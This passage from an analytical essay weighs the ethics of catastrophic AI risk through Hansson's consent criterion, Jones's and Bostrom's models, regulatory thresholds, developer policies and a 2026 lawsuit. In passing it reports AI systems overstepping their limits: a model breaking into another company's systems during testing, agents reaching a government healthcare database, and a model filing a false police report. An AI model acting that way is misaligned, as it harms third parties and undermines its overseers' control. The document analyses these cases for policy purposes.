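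Now suppose that one of the million, Ms Smith, refuses to accept the risk. Her refusal doesn't change any number in the table. The company can't exempt her from the risk, because the catastrophe would kill her too, and if she can veto the release, 150 people will die. Hansson's right against risk can be overridden, so it doesn't give her a veto. But her risk is ten times the highest threshold usually used for a negligible risk, so the company has to show that her exposure is part of an equitable system that works to her advantage. The release clearly works to her advantage, because it cuts her risk of death by a third. Whether the system is equitable depends on facts that aren't in the table, such as who gets the profits and whether she had any say.

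Hansson's criterion makes more difference if all 150 live in the north, where half the population lives. Release then lowers each northerner's risk from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 and raises each southerner's from zero to 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths are still 100 with release and 150 without. An ex ante contractualist would still release, because a northerner loses more from refusal than a southerner loses from release. Hansson's criterion forbids release unless the southerners get a fair return, such as a share of the profits or protection from a danger the northerners create.

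### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing human extinction each year. A planner decides how many years to run it before switching it off for good.

Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and puts 1% of the value of being alive at risk, so it is worth having as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that this ratio is currently about six in the United States. It rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and they have a better life to lose. How soon it reaches ten depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls.

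| Value of an extra dollar when consumption rises 1% | Years of AI | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls 1% (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Falls 2% | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the limit drops from ten to five, which is below today's level of six, so the planner never starts. Jones's second model lets AI improve health as well. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do, so a planner who would accept only a few per cent risk of extinction for faster growth alone might accept about 25% if AI also halved the death rate.

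The planner's caution comes entirely from the utility function, as it did for the utilitarian who took the square root of total welfare. She has no special aversion to everyone dying together. The model also has no group like the southerners, because everyone in it shares the growth and the danger equally. It can therefore show that a risk is too large even for people who get their full share of the benefits, but not that a smaller risk is acceptable for people who get less.

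In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the value of a statistical life instead. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much risk the spending removes. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most versions of his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if one gives no weight to future generations.

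The $100,000 is a rough figure, because the EPA thinks its value of a statistical life applies only to risks of up to 0.1%, and this risk is 1%. Few people could pay that much to avoid it. But the conclusion would hold even if the figure were far too high, since actual spending on AI safety is far below 1% of GDP. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on the longtermist argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

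### Risky surgery for everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses similar reasoning to argue for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is ordinary ageing and disease. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting only people who already exist.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would extend that to 1,400. Launching it raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom's later models add progress in safety, discounting and the declining value of extra years. In these models, high risks of catastrophe are often still worth accepting, and giving priority to the worse off further shortens the wait before launch. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to develop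 the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

Waiting matters because safety work can reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the picture of developers rolling "grim cosmic dice", since the size of the risk depends on how they build AI. In the million-person case, suppose 150 people die every year until release, and a year of safety work would halve the danger. If the company waits a year, 150 people die and the safety work prevents 50 expected deaths, so it should release now. If the initial danger were 1 in 1,000, the same work would prevent 500 expected deaths, so the company should wait.

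One critic compared the 97% figure to a deal that kills 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the other 3%. The arithmetic is the same, because if a lottery chose the 3%, people would have an average of 42 years left to live instead of 40. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models include some of the factors it omits.

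The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A surgeon must not operate on a patient who refuses, but a few companies would make a single decision about superintelligence for about 8 billion people. Bostrom's models could show at most that developing it is good for people, which is evidence that they would agree to it if they cared only about their own years of life. A reader discussing *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that they have such preferences.

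Counting future people makes an even larger difference. A planner who counts everyone who might live over the next million years could wait decades to remove a small risk of extinction. Bostrom suggests that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, and doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He adds that governments usually act on an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries. This describes governments fairly, but it doesn't show that they are right. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls this position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

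### Proposed limits on AI risk

Regulators of other dangerous industries rarely calculate the best moment to proceed. They set a limit and ask whether an activity stays below it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider how to do this for the most capable AI systems. They distinguish limits on the computing power used in training, on what a model can do, and on the *risk* itself, meaning how likely harm is and how severe. Risk is what matters, but it is much harder to estimate than capability. They therefore recommend a sequence:

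1. Decide how much risk is acceptable for each type of harm.
2. Model the paths by which a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.
4. Test models for that ability, and require the safeguards when a model has it.

The limit in the first step can be a single expected harm, or a set of probabilities for different numbers of deaths, like a frequency–number curve. Regulators have mostly copied limits from other industries. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, the accepted frequencies range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. If the catastrophe in the million-person case could happen only within a year of release, its probability is 100 times the most lenient of these limits. The system would exceed the limit even though it prevents more expected deaths than it causes, because such limits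 apply only to the deaths an activity causes.

A cost–benefit test would include the 150 lives. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need one, since its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. But the test requires someone to decide how to weigh scientific advances against deaths, and how cautious to be when both are poorly known. Many industries combine the two approaches by forbidding risks above an upper limit and requiring companies to keep reducing risks below it until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

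The number of categories also matters. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, but replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A regulator who sets separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems has to check the total too, because a developer could stay just inside every limit and still impose almost three times the risk that a single limit allows.

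Koessler and colleagues conclude that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for any decision to rest on a risk threshold alone. They mention the consent of the people affected as another possible criterion, but don't develop it.

### What developers promise

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put safeguards in place to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Under the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes regular reports explaining whether the benefits justify the risks. It no longer promises to meet its own recommendations for the whole industry if its rivals don't. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

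The company can therefore defend a release partly by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers unavoidably create. The board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve such an argument. The argument can easily mislead. Suppose a rival's system already has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the million. Another system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so raises the total danger by only a tenth, but it still adds about 100 expected deaths. If the rival's system has already saved the 150, the new one saves nobody. The argument works only if Anthropic's release makes other systems safer or displaces more dangerous ones. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company takes its rivals' risks as given, each may be reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

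OpenAI's policy has a similar escape clause. Fortune reported in 2025 that the company said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It bases safeguards on a system's capabilities and doesn't specify a maximum acceptable probability of such harm. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and that the model needed stronger safeguards for release.

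By then, OpenAI had already decided to rewrite the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into another AI company's systems during testing. OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, so it hadn't been monitoring it. The company now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing power. Judge Hand's formula compares this kind of burden with the expected loss, and here the victim was a third party.

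Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, agree to define measurable tiers of risk, justify the limits they set and leave a safety margin. They may proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Like the two companies' policies, the code gives no figure for an acceptable chance of mass death and no way for the people exposed to the risk to refuse it.

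### The suit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups tried to refuse the risk on the public's behalf by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

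The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists harms to third parties that have already happened. OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, and one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. As evidence of larger dangers, the plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own statements, such as Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

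These warnings, like Ivey's memo in the Malibu case, suggest that a company knew of the danger and went ahead. Viscusi's worry applies here too, since the plaintiffs would have had less to quote if the company's executives had never discussed the odds. But the AI companies gave their warnings in public, often while asking for regulation, whereas Ivey's memo was internal.

The plaintiffs also cite a statement by Anthropic to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If so, the victims can't be compensated afterwards, which is the usual answer to an unfair risk. The threat of having to pay damages also gives companies too little reason to prevent such a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns. These are good arguments for stopping a danger in advance instead of suing over it.

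An injunction would also do harm, and in the million-person case it would cause 50 more expected deaths than it prevented. If the chance that everyone dies were 25%, release would cause 250,000 expected deaths, and the 150 from an injunction would hardly matter. However, Amodei's figure covers more than extinction, and he denies that the odds are fixed. An order against five companies also wouldn't bind their foreign rivals. No court had ruled on these questions by mid-November.

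### Asking the people exposed

Surveys suggest that many Americans would not agree to the largest risks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 64% of 2,000 adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 55% of adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Such control is close to the influence over risk exposure that Hansson's 2013 criterion requires.

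Survey results can't substitute for each person's consent or refusal, though. If 64% had been in favour, the other 36% would still not have agreed. The answers also depend on which risks people imagine. Someone who wants proof of safety before development might still accept a 1 in 10,000 risk that replaced a larger one. Surveys are better evidence of which limits a democratic government could defend than of individual consent.

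Consent is much easier to get when only the user is at risk. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how oversight loosens in stages: a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Patients who don't trust it can see a doctor instead.

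The stages also let people learn what they are agreeing to. If the physician finds no serious mistake in the first 100 prescriptions, and mistakes are independent, the true rate is very probably below 3%. After 500 without one, it is very probably below 0.6%. Showing in the same way that a danger is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and people would have to be able to survive a failure in any of them. Starting with 100 users doesn't limit the danger to them if the system could help one of them start an epidemic.
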